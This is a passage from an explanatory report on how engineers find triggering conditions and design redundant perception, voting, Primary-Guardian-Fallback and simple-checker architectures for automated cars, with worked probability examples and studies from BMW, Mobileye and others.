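The gates are all or nothing, which suits a broken wire better than low sun. Low sun only makes a late detection by the camera more likely, though much more likely if the windscreen is dirty. A Bayesian network can express this. Each condition is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table with the probability of its states for every combination of its causes. In the following invented example, the windscreen is dirty in 10% of encounters with pedestrians and the sun is low in 5%, independently of each other.

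| Windscreen | Sun | Share of encounters | Rate of late detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | High | 85.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dirty | High | 9.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Clean | Low | 4.5% | 1 in 500 |
| Dirty | Low | 0.5% | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives about 5.2 late detections per 10,000 encounters. Engineers can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. Almost half of the late detections (48%) occur in the encounters described by the last row, which make up only one in 200 of all encounters.

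They can also use the network to compare measures. If the car washes its windscreen whenever the sun is low, the rate in the last row drops to that of the third, and the total falls to about 2.8 per 10,000. If the car turns the function off in low sun, the rate falls further, to about 1.9 per 10,000 of the remaining encounters, but the driver loses the function for every trip into a low sun.

The network can support this choice, which a cause tree could not, but it needs far more information. The most important figure here, 1 in 20, describes a combination that test drivers seldom meet, so testing would provide the least data where it is most needed. The network also has no node for a condition that nobody has thought of.

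### Varying the conditions in experiments

Engineers can also look for triggers without a theory of what causes what. In factor screening, they vary conditions that might matter, such as sun, dirt, rain and speed, in a simulation or on a test track, and measure which ones change the result.

The obvious procedure, starting from normal conditions and changing one factor at a time, misses effects that arise only when factors occur together, which statisticians call interactions. In the invented example, an engineer who used this procedure would measure 1 late detection in 1,000 with a dirty windscreen and 1 in 500 with a low sun. Adding the two increases to the normal rate, she would expect about 1 in 345 when both occur. The true rate is 1 in 20, which she would not discover because she never tested both together.

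Werling and colleagues compare varying one factor at a time with a full factorial design, which covers every combination of the chosen settings. In a simulated example from BMW's wider safety method, 96 runs of the full factorial design found an effect and an interaction that 100 runs varying one factor at a time had missed.

Fewer runs could find an ordinary effect that more runs had missed because every run in a factorial design provides information about every factor. Suppose there are five factors with two settings each (an illustration, not BMW's set-up). They form 32 combinations, so 96 runs cover each combination three times, and for any one factor the engineers can compare 48 runs with 48 others. Changing one factor at a time requires six set-ups, the normal one and five variations. One hundred runs then leave about 17 for each, and random variation can easily hide a real effect when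 17 runs are compared with 17 others.

The number of combinations doubles with each added two-setting factor and passes a million at 20 factors. Conrad and Schildbach faced this problem when they planned simulations of extreme values for wind, friction, tyre stiffness and similar quantities. To keep the number manageable, they proposed testing extremes only in pairs, with nearly everything else at its normal value. Such tests would miss a triggering condition that requires three extremes at once.

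Engineers still have to make a list for the experiments, because somebody has to choose the factors. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) describe a related method in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. It generates test scenarios by combining parameter values, and they list its dependence on expert knowledge as one of its difficulties. An experiment also measures the size of each effect, which neither STPA nor the highway chauffeur study does. The scenario-specific noise limits in *When and How Severely* share this advantage.

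### Language models as analysts

Writing thousands of table entries takes experts a long time, so several research groups have tried using large language models for part of the work. Balu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to write safety requirements for the perception system of Apollo, an open driving platform. They took 58 questions and reference answers from an existing safety analysis of Apollo. Each question named a component, a known insufficiency and in some cases a triggering condition. In one question, the component was the camera pipeline for detecting and tracking obstacles, and the insufficiency was that its performance drops in moderate rain. The reference answer was that this drop must not lead to a wrong estimate of the state of vehicles or other obstacles.

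The team compared three set-ups over ten runs. In the first, the model answered unaided. In the second, a standard search tool gave it passages from the Apollo documents and from standards, including ISO 21448. In the third, software agents for individual documents chose what to retrieve. GPT-3.5 also graded how similar each answer was to the reference, and the scores were about the same with or without the documents.

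Balu and colleagues argue that the measure overlooks useful detail that an answer adds to the reference. On the rain question, the unaided model gave roughly the reference answer. With the standard search, it added that the car should activate other sensors, and with the agents, it named the radar and lidar that Apollo has. An engineer might well prefer the last answer, but the evidence is a few selected examples.

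The experiment also doesn't test the hardest part of the job, which is finding the triggers. The question already contains the insufficiency and often the trigger, so the model only has to state what must not follow from them. A better test would withhold the trigger and count how many known triggers the model finds, ideally including some that human analysts missed at first. Newer models would very likely write better requirements, but the results with GPT-3.5 cannot show whether they would find more triggers.

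Balu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts that came closer to the full task. One group had language models carry out STPA for emergency braking and concluded that human experts still had to complement the result. Another automated the grading of hazards and found that the model confused "shall" with "should", the words standards use to distinguish requirements from recommendations.

### The price of restriction and handover

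When engineers can't remove a weakness, they can take the condition out of the ODD. Conrad and Schildbach began with motorway driving at temperatures from −20 °C to +50 °C. After the analysis the minimum was +4 °C, and the road had to have a game fence to keep out boar and deer. They also capped the speed so that the car can always stop within the six seconds its planner looks ahead:

v_max = T × a

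where T is the six seconds and a is the deceleration that the road surface allows. At 5 m/s² the cap is 108 km/h. On the slipperiest surface in the original ODD, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the tyres can manage about 1.5 m/s², and the cap would be about 32 km/h. No one would want to use the function on a motorway at that speed, so little is lost by excluding ice altogether.

The minimum temperature restricts use more, because it also rules out dry, ice-free roads on many winter days. The owner then drives herself, on days that may be difficult for people too. The restriction removes the risk of winter driving from the manufacturer's calculation, but some of that risk remains when she drives.

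A restriction also works only if something enforces it. Becker and colleagues consider reversible lanes, which carry traffic one way in the morning and the other way in the evening. They propose excluding lanes without an adequate barrier against oncoming traffic, but point out that a driver may not know which barriers are adequate and may switch the system on anyway. The car therefore has to detect unsuitable lanes using maps, satellite positioning and its sensors. Standard satellite positioning is accurate only to between 2 and 5 metres, and maps go out of date, so enforcing the restriction introduces further triggering conditions.

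Handing over to the driver has the same drawback. Of the 22 misuse-related triggers in the highway chauffeur study, 12 concern the interface between car and driver, and several of those arise during the handover. The system may return control when its time limit expires, even if the driver is not paying attention, or in a situation no driver could master in time. It may also delay the request because it predicts that conditions will improve, leaving too little time. The list also includes cases where the driver is asleep or ill.

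Restriction and handover are therefore sound measures against conditions that are easy to recognise and slow to arrive, such as nightfall or the end of a motorway. They are much less effective against sudden fog. At Level 4, designers cannot rely on handover at all.

### An unfinished list

Every method so far depends on someone having thought of a behaviour, cause or factor, and none can show that the resulting list is complete. Becker and colleagues interviewed industry experts, who agreed that developers will probably never identify all unknown hazardous scenarios. Those they miss become part of the residual risk. An auditor can confirm that every listed trigger has a measure, but cannot audit triggers missing from the list.

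Defenders of this view reply that the list does not have to be complete on the day of release, because the monitoring that Clause 13 requires after sale continues the search. Patel and colleagues likewise expect developers to keep adjusting their specifications as they learn how systems behave in real traffic. One chance discovery can also lead to many others. The interviewed experts described how a new type of scenario from a road test becomes the starting point for simulations of its variants. A remedy can also go to every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

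The reply works well for conditions that cause a noticeable event, such as hard braking or a driver grabbing the wheel. It is weaker for missed objects, which leave no record unless the car hits them or another sensor detects them. Someone also has to be the first to encounter each new condition, and at Level 4 there may be no one to brake. A later section covers the statistical question of how often these first encounters will happen.

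Manufacturers still have good reason to do the analysis, since releasing a car with a known, untreated trigger would be hard to defend. But the car in the fog also needs protection against conditions its designers never listed, and that protection has to come from how its components work together.

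## The view that different channels should vote

Suppose the car in the fog has a radar and a lidar as well as its camera. Each sensor can independently detect the pedestrian and request braking, and the car brakes as soon as two of them request it. If the camera misses him for a reason no engineer had listed, the car still stops if the radar and lidar detect him in time.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of camera-based driver assistance, and BMW both build on this idea. They start from the claim that engineers can neither make a single perception channel good enough nor prove that it is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a limit of one accident-causing error in 10⁹ hours of driving. Testing a complete system against that limit would take more than 10⁹ hours, which the paper equates with recording 3.3 million cars for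 a year. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three times as many hours, as in the false-braking test described earlier.

Voting relies on the expectation that two channels using different physics should seldom be wrong together. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone: "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" The comparison works for software bugs but less well for fog, which can impair both channels at once, just as a tunnel can cut off both phones' signals.

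### Two out of three

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three sensors miss a pedestrian. The car fails to brake if exactly two of them miss him or if all three do. If the sensors err independently, the probability that sensors 1 and 2 miss him while sensor 3 detects him is p₁p₂(1 − p₃). The other two pairs work the same way, and all three miss him with probability p₁p₂p₃. Adding the four cases gives

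p = p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁p₃(1 − p₂) + p₂p₃(1 − p₁) + p₁p₂p₃

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar. In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. To estimate each miss probability, they add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, a standard Bayesian correction that avoids treating a sensor as perfect because it hasn't missed yet. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. With these values, the formula gives a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that the car fails to brake, or about one in 91,000 encounters.

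Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times as much data. Werling and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the point clearly, so they are somewhat unrealistic.

As in the earlier example with two channels, the saving depends on the channels failing independently, which the team openly assumes. If the complete car had stopped correctly in all 1,000 encounters, the same correction would support a failure probability no lower than 1/1002. The encounters cannot show that joint misses are a hundred times rarer than that, so engineers have to argue it from what they know about the sensors.

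### Why neither one nor three

A car with three channels could also brake whenever any one of them requests it, or only when all three do. The table compares the rules for three invented channels that err independently. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on one clear stretch of road in 1,000.

| Rule | Missed pedestrians | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
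| Any one of three may brake | 1 in 1 billion | about 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | about 3 in 1 million | about 3 in 1 million |
| All three must agree | about 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The any-one and all-three rules each reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as in ISO's example with two sensors. Compared with a single channel, the any-one rule triples false braking, and the all-three rule triples missed pedestrians. The two-out-of-three rule is the only one that still gives the right result when a single channel makes either kind of error. Werling and colleagues therefore call it "often a suitable compromise".

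Under this compromise, the car does not act on a correct report from only one channel. Suppose the radar detects a pedestrian in fog at 40 m, the lidar at 30 m and the camera at 12 m. The car starts to brake when the second channel detects him, at 30 m, and needs 23 m to stop. In thicker fog, the lidar may not detect him until 15 m, and the car then hits him at about 33 km/h. Under the any-one rule it would have stopped, because the radar detected him early enough.

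### How much the channels may have in common

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not require full independence. They call two errors "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second)

When c = 1, the two channels err together no more often than they would by chance, and when c = 5, they may err together up to five times as often as they would by chance. The condition is one-sided because channels that err together less often than chance cause no problem.

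A two-out-of-three vote misses a danger only if at least one pair of channels misses it. There are three pairs. If each channel misses with probability at most p, each pair does so with probability at most cp², and the vote therefore misses with probability at most

3cp²

The same bound holds for false alarms, so the probability of either kind of error is at most 6cp². For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, that is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the limit of 10⁻⁹. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each channel requires on the order of 10⁵ hours of recorded driving, while testing the whole system would require 10⁹.

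The bound holds for any c, but it helps only if c is small, and c can be very large even when the overlap between channels looks modest. Suppose each channel misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, and a tenth of those misses coincide with a miss by any given other channel. Each pair then misses together with probability 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times the probability if their misses were independent. With c = 10,000, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,000 times the limit. For better channels, the same one-tenth overlap means an even larger c, because p is smaller.

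Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because of the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles. Bad weather confuses a camera, but metal does not. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade both camera and lidar, so for this pair the argument relies on the two sensors making different kinds of error. In such weather, a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar tends to report objects that are not there because its beam reflects off particles in the air. The two would then rarely make the same mistake.

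They also expect the car to slow down in such conditions, because a degraded channel would report that high speed is dangerous, and an unnecessary stop from low speed does little harm. These arguments are plausible, but they are about sensors in general. A later section looks at how often real channels fail together.

### When the answer is not yes or no

When three channels vote on whether the car should brake, at least two must agree because there are only two possible answers. But the lane's position can take a continuous range of values, so three channels may give three different answers. Averaging them can be worse than choosing any one. If one channel places the lane on the left branch of a fork and another places it on the right, the average path leads into the barrier between them.

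Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) for such cases. The Primary predicts where the lane is. The Guardian only judges whether that prediction is valid. The Fallback makes its own prediction. The car follows the Primary if the Guardian accepts its prediction and the Fallback otherwise.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state as a theorem that if each of the three fails independently with probability at most ε, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². A proof only needs to go through the four possible combinations of Primary and Guardian:

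| Primary | Guardian | The car follows | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, accepts | Primary | Never |
| Right | Wrong, rejects | Fallback | Only if the Fallback is wrong too |
| Wrong | Right, rejects | Fallback | Only if the Fallback is wrong too |
| Wrong | Wrong, accepts | Primary | Always |

In every row where the result can be wrong, at least two of the three components have failed. Adding the probabilities of those rows gives the formula for two-out-of-three voting, with the Primary, Guardian and Fallback in place of the three sensors.

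For yes-or-no questions, the scheme is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's illustration, the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback. If the camera and radar give the same answer on whether to brake, the car follows it. If they differ, the car follows the lidar's answer, which must match one of the other two.

Unlike a yes-or-no vote, PGF also needs a boundary between valid and invalid predictions. A lane estimate is never exactly right, so engineers must decide how many centimetres of error the Guardian should tolerate. If the tolerance is too tight, the car keeps switching to the Fallback, and if it is too loose, the Guardian accepts predictions that lead the car out of its lane. The proof treats both as failures of the Guardian, so its ε has to cover the two together. The Guardian also has to err independently of the Primary, which is unlikely if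 both use the same camera image.

Channels with continuous outputs can also vote on which of them to trust before their data is combined. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a research design that runs several learned perception models in parallel. When a monitor finds that one deviates significantly from the others, a voter excludes it, and the car fuses the remaining outputs. A separate perception path without AI serves as a fallback. This design keeps more information than a vote on braking because all the accepted models contribute to the fused output. But when the other models share an error, the voter excludes the one correct model, just as the vote ignored the radar in thick fog.

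### Separate channels or one fused picture

Most developers combine camera, radar and lidar data into one world model, a process called sensor fusion, instead of letting the sensors vote. Mobileye objects that fused sensors complement each other but do not back each other up, since the car depends on all of them to build a single picture. Eight days after the crash in Tempe, Shashua (2018) wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* that fusing sensors "is good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". The Uber car in that crash illustrates the problem well, because its sensors all fed one classification process.

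Mobileye therefore developed two complete systems, one that drives with cameras only and one that drives with radar and lidar only, and ran a separate fleet of test cars for each. Each system builds its own world model and checks it against Mobileye's rules for safe distances. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* calls the camera system the "backbone" of the finished vehicle, to which the radar and lidar system is added for safety. Each system is also diverse internally. The camera system, for instance, detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. Mobileye expects that having two separate systems will reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

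However, when only two systems vote and they disagree, there is no majority. Mobileye argues that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two systems' miss probabilities. That holds only if the car reacts whenever either system detects the object, and then the false alarms of both add up. PGF solves this, but it needs a third component that can check the first one's output.

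Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's second objection is to feeding all sensors into one large neural network and letting it learn how to combine them. They construct a toy problem in which the network must predict whether a quantity y is +1 or −1. Two simple inputs, representing radar and lidar, each equal y except in a small fraction ε of cases. A third, representing the camera, is equally accurate, but only after the network has learned to multiply it by two other inputs.

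If engineers train one network per sensor and take the majority, the error falls to the order of ε². If they train one network on all the sensors together, the error stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as learning the camera alone would take, or about 1,000 times as long when ε is one in 1,000. The network soon gets nearly every example right using the easy inputs, so only the rare examples on which those inputs fail still train it to use the camera. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call this the shortcut learning problem.

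The example, which comes from a company that sells the alternative, shows how joint training can waste a good sensor. It doesn't show that real driving networks waste sensors to the same extent, and developers could presumably avoid much of the problem by training each sensor's part of the network separately before joining the parts.

### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW's design uses both methods, with a fused picture for ordinary driving and separate channels for safety. Werling and colleagues explain it with a motorway hazard in which the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. Under their illustrative risk budget, the system may fail to avoid a collision in at most one in 2 million such encounters. Showing this for a single channel would take about 2 million trials without a failure. The situation arises only once in 50 hours of driving, so field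 tests would take far too long, and nobody can stage it 2 million times on a test track.

With a two-out-of-three vote of independent channels, each channel may fail about once in 2,450 encounters, because the vote then fails in about 3 × (1/2,450)² of encounters, or one in 2 million. A test team can manage about 2,450 trials.

In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues describe, a comfort channel normally drives the car. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each track the objects ahead and check whether the car keeps a safe distance from them, allowing for measurement errors and delays. If the comfort channel does not react sufficiently and at least two of the three checks indicate that emergency braking is needed, the car brakes. The three checks ignore comfort, which keeps them simple, and the comfort channel is not responsible for avoiding the collision. The team trains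 the three channels' neural networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous errors less likely.

The production system, Personal Pilot L3, is slightly more complicated. Its comfort channel fuses all the sensors and accounts for safety limits as it plans. Three safety checks, each computed from one sensor channel, monitor the state of the car. If the car violates two or more of them, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles PGF, with the comfort channel as the Primary, the three checks together as the Guardian, and the fallback trajectory as the Fallback.

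In the example, all three channels rely on the same estimate of where the car's own lane runs to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. This estimate is based on camera, map and satellite positioning. Werling and colleagues leave errors in it out of the example for simplicity, noting that it has redundancy of its own. But if the estimate placed the lane wrongly, all three channels could dismiss the same stopped vehicle, and voting would not correct the mistake.

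### On the road in 2026

BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced Personal Pilot L3 for customers in Germany. The system stayed on sale for about two years. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW planned to drop it with the 7 Series facelift in late April 2026 because the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in only a few situations. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW is focusing for now on Level 2+, advanced assistance in which the driver remains responsible. BMW said that demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable, according to BMWBlog.

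These reasons are commercial and don't count against the safety of the design, but the system's record is only weak evidence that the design is safe. BMWBlog lists rain, roadworks and temperatures below 3 °C among the conditions in which the system would not work. Different sensors are supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses in bad weather, and BMW's customers never used the vote in those conditions.

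Mobileye has put the camera half of its design into consumer cars as SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. The complete design has taken longer. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) still placed the commercial use of self-driving vehicles "on the near horizon".

### The case for cameras alone

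Tesla, the best-known developer of camera-only driving, rejects the idea that more kinds of sensor make a car safer. In a post on X in August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which reading the car should use. He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

Some of this is right. In a car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, a radar that often misclassifies metal objects as obstacles adds false braking and, if the camera is much better, prevents few additional collisions. The developer may well be better off without that radar. In a car with two sensors and no rule for settling disagreements, engineers have to decide which one to trust.

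A three-way vote or a PGF scheme is a rule for settling disagreements between sensors, and it can settle them wrongly. In thick fog, for example, the camera and lidar outvoted the radar. But turning off the radar and lidar would not have helped the pedestrian, because the camera detected him only at 12 m. A car with only cameras has fewer disagreements to resolve, but it has no other kind of sensor to provide evidence that a camera might be wrong.

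The economic argument for cameras is stronger, and Mobileye accepts much of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list low price among the main advantages of cameras, along with high resolution and the texture needed to read lane markings or a pedestrian's intentions. A cheap system can go into millions of cars, which can send back driving data for training the next version. About 3.3 million American drivers together drive 10⁹ hours in a year, so a large manufacturer could collect the amount of data that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called unrealistic in 2017. They would answer that any change to the planning software means collecting the data again.

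Camera-only developers can also build some redundancy by using different algorithms and several cameras, as Mobileye does inside its camera system. These channels can catch one another's recognition errors, for instance when one algorithm doesn't recognise an odd-shaped vehicle but another still measures its distance. They help much less in low sun or fog, which degrade the images they all use.

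## The view that a simple checker should overrule a complex planner

A vote needs several channels that can each perceive the road well, and building even one is expensive. Other designers would use just one complex, learned system to do the driving, with a checker that can veto its plans and is small enough to verify. If the checker stops every dangerous manoeuvre, engineers don't have to prove that the learned system is safe, only show that it drives well enough to keep vetoes rare.

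Lane-keeping systems already use a simple checker, a limiter that prevents violent jerks of the steering wheel. Engineers can test it thoroughly because it needs no perception. A checker also reduces the work of each update, since developers can retrain the planner every month without verifying the checker again.

Few dangers, however, are as easy to recognise as a jerk of the wheel.

### From Simplex to Kopetz's four subsystems

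The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the approach for control systems with an architecture called Simplex. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller stands by. Engineers calculate in advance the set of states, such as positions and speeds, from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. When the machine approaches the edge of that set, a monitor switches to the simple controller. Inside the set, the unverified controller can issue any command without causing an accident.

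Letting a simple checker overrule a complex planner works if engineers know every relevant variable beforehand and can measure it. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call this the "closed world assumption" and relax it for cars. Their design has a nominal channel that drives and a simpler supervisor channel that checks it for critical errors. When the supervisor finds one, it takes over and makes an emergency stop or steers to the side of the road. They prefer model-based algorithms for the supervisor because engineers can follow how those algorithms reach a result.

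Designers of embedded computers call this pairing doer/checker. *SafeDSE* (2026) lists what each variant of the pattern can detect. In the basic variant, the checker detects implausible outputs from the doer. If the checker runs on its own processor, it keeps working when the doer's processor breaks. Neither property helps when the doer misses the pedestrian in the fog, because an empty road is a plausible output.

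Hermann Kopetz, an Austrian specialist in fault-tolerant computing, divides an automated driving system into four subsystems. One drives the car in normal conditions. A monitoring subsystem builds its own picture of the road and checks whether the planned path is safe. A third keeps computing a path to a safe stop, and a decision subsystem sends either the normal path or the safe-stop path to the steering and brakes. The design resembles Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback. Kopetz requires only the decision subsystem to be simple enough to verify fully. He accepts that the other three, including the monitor, are too complex to be free of errors, and relies on their separate designs to keep an error in one from spreading to the others. This gives up part of the advantage of a simple checker, since the subsystem that judges whether a path is safe is itself complex.

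The savings may also be smaller than hoped. Törngren and colleagues expect a monitor to let developers build the nominal channel to a lower ASIL. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 allows this only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself. Perception channels that sometimes miss objects don't meet it by themselves, so every channel in BMW's concept keeps the original ASIL.

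### What a possibly perfect checker is worth

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, because the same difficult encounter may cause both to fail. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that a multiplication is valid for a system with a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it may contain no errors. For B, they use the probability that it is imperfect rather than the probability that it fails on a given occasion. B is imperfect if it would fail in at least one situation it could ever meet.

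The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails on a given occasion) ≤ p_A × q_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on that occasion and q_B is the probability that B is imperfect. The multiplication is valid because B's perfection does not vary from one occasion to the next. Fog makes A more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect B imperfect. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. If A fails once in 10,000 encounters and engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, the system fails at most once in a million.

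B counts as perfect only if its behavior is always safe, even where its written requirements are wrong. The two probabilities are estimates, and multiplying their averages gives too low a figure if the same mistaken hazard analysis could have misled both development teams. The bound covers only dangers that both channels fail to prevent, so false alarms need a separate calculation.

For cars, the usefulness of Littlewood and Rushby's result depends on the first condition. A program that compares two distances can be perfect, so the result strongly supports simple rules. It gives no support to a checker's perception, because a detector that has to work in fog will certainly fail somewhere, which makes q_B equal to 1 and leaves only p_A, the failure rate of the complex channel alone.

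### The RSS following distance

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper for Mobileye. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, the one under the checker's control.
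- v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least deceleration with which it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car could manage.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third gives the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

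If both cars are doing 60 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 7 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap has to be about 13.5 m. If designers count on only 5 m/s² of braking from their own car, the gap has to be about 22 m, and in dense traffic other drivers will pull into a gap that size. The arithmetic is easy to verify, but designers have to choose the values by judging how other people drive.

In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) also doubt that the rules are sufficient. They argue that RSS assures safety only if every vehicle follows it, which is unlikely with people on the road, and that some complex situations need a response that simple rules don't allow.

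A more serious limit appears when the object ahead is stationary. With v_f = 0 and no acceleration during the response time, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance. At 60 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 8 m before it brakes and 20 m while braking, for a total of 28 m. If the perception software first detects a stopped obstacle at 20 m, the car hits it at more than 38 km/h, whereas with an initial speed of 48 km/h it would just have stopped in time.

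The checker made no mistake. Until the obstacle was 20 m away, its world model showed an empty road, and each plan it checked was safe on that road. It then vetoed the plan immediately, but too late. Any checker that uses the planner's world model has this limit, however rigorously engineers have verified it. Hanselaar and colleagues consider designs with one world model and no backup planner better suited to low speeds in controlled surroundings.

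### A second world model for the checker

The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own world model, preferably built from other sensors and simpler software. If the planned path runs into an object in this safety world model, a fallback program stops the car, usually with emergency braking. The car overlooks an obstacle only if both world models lack it. But a ghost object in the safety world model also triggers emergency braking, even when the main perception is correct.

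Some designers go further and compare the two world models directly. This can reveal an error before it leads to a dangerous plan, for example when one model lacks a vehicle in the next lane. Hanselaar and colleagues object that different perception systems constantly differ in ways that don't matter, and that each such difference can stop the car.

In one variant, the planner may use only the space that both world models show as free. A ghost then reduces the space available, and the planner can slow down or steer around it without triggering the fallback. This makes the ride more cautious but reduces emergency stops. It also links the development of the two perception systems, which can make their errors more similar.

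Other designers add two safety world models and use RSS to check every plan against these and the main model. The car then drives into an obstacle only if all three models miss it. But each added model can also contain obstacles that aren't there, and these designs still have only one full planner. If that planner can't find a way around an obstacle, the checker can brake or restrict the steering, but it can't finish the journey.

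### A detector simple enough to verify

None of this makes the checker's perception verifiable. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues try to make it verifiable by narrowing the task. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in its way and how far off it is, but not what it is. In the four fatal crashes for which they found public investigation reports, the automation had failed to detect an obstacle or, as in Tempe, had lost track of a pedestrian because it kept changing how it classified them.

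Their checker uses Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm without machine learning. It examines the angle between neighbouring lidar points, which is shallow on flat ground and steep where something stands on the road. From the geometry, the team derived a condition under which the algorithm is certain to separate an obstacle from the ground. For the lidar in their simulation it is

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

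where y is the obstacle's height and x its distance, both in metres. The back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, meets the condition up to about 21 m away. The car has to be able to stop within that distance, which limits its speed to

v_max = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

where a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the detection distance minus a safety margin. With a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m, the limit is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

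The delay is optimistic, since the algorithm alone takes 0.04 s on one embedded computer the paper cites. With the half-second delay of the RSS example, the speed limit falls to about 52 km/h. The limit also depends on the lowest obstacle the car must detect. An object 0.3 m high, roughly the height of a person lying in the road, is certain to be detected only within 9 m, which lowers the limit to about 41 km/h even with the shorter delay.

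Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. An automatic comparison counted 163 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision as possible misses. After inspecting these by hand, the team attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and 10 to a vehicle that the software had split in two, which left no true misses. Many labels show the same object in successive moments, so the test covered fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles.

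They also simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle that they had deleted from the output of Apollo, the driving software. Below 64 km/h, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked immediately. Above that speed, there were more collisions than with immediate braking.

The guarantee applies only to obstacles that stand still or move away, and only if the lidar's beams reach them and return. The pedestrian in the fog meets neither condition. *Synergistic Redundancy*, an earlier version of the work, gives a rule of thumb that in bad weather the lidar's range shrinks in proportion to how strongly the air absorbs the beam. A lidar that reaches 100 m in clear air would reach 1 m in dense fog. The simulated car could then keep the guarantee only by driving at about 13 km/h or less, which makes it hardly usable.

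Perception Simplex can also brake for an obstacle beside the car's lane, because it treats the whole field of view alike. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such braking by relaxing the separation between the safety layer and the learned system. The safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection to sort obstacles into three zones. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. If the planner supports it, the safety layer also reports the obstacle to the planner, which can try a new path before the safety layer brakes.

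The paper proves that borrowing a learned output keeps the original guarantee if that output is independent of the function under protection. It therefore bars the safety layer from using anything that feeds into the obstacle detector. But when the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both wrong, borrowing the lane detector's output makes the new design less safe than Perception Simplex. In a hypothetical example, each error alone leads to unsafe behaviour half the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, the car behaves unsafely in 75% of cases without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the new design.

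"Independent" here means that neither function uses the other's output. In the tested system, one learned model produces both from the same cameras and lidar, so a single condition could make both wrong at once. The proof doesn't cover that case, which SOTIF engineers worry about most. The simulations used clear weather, static obstacles and no other traffic.

### Cross-checking complete channels

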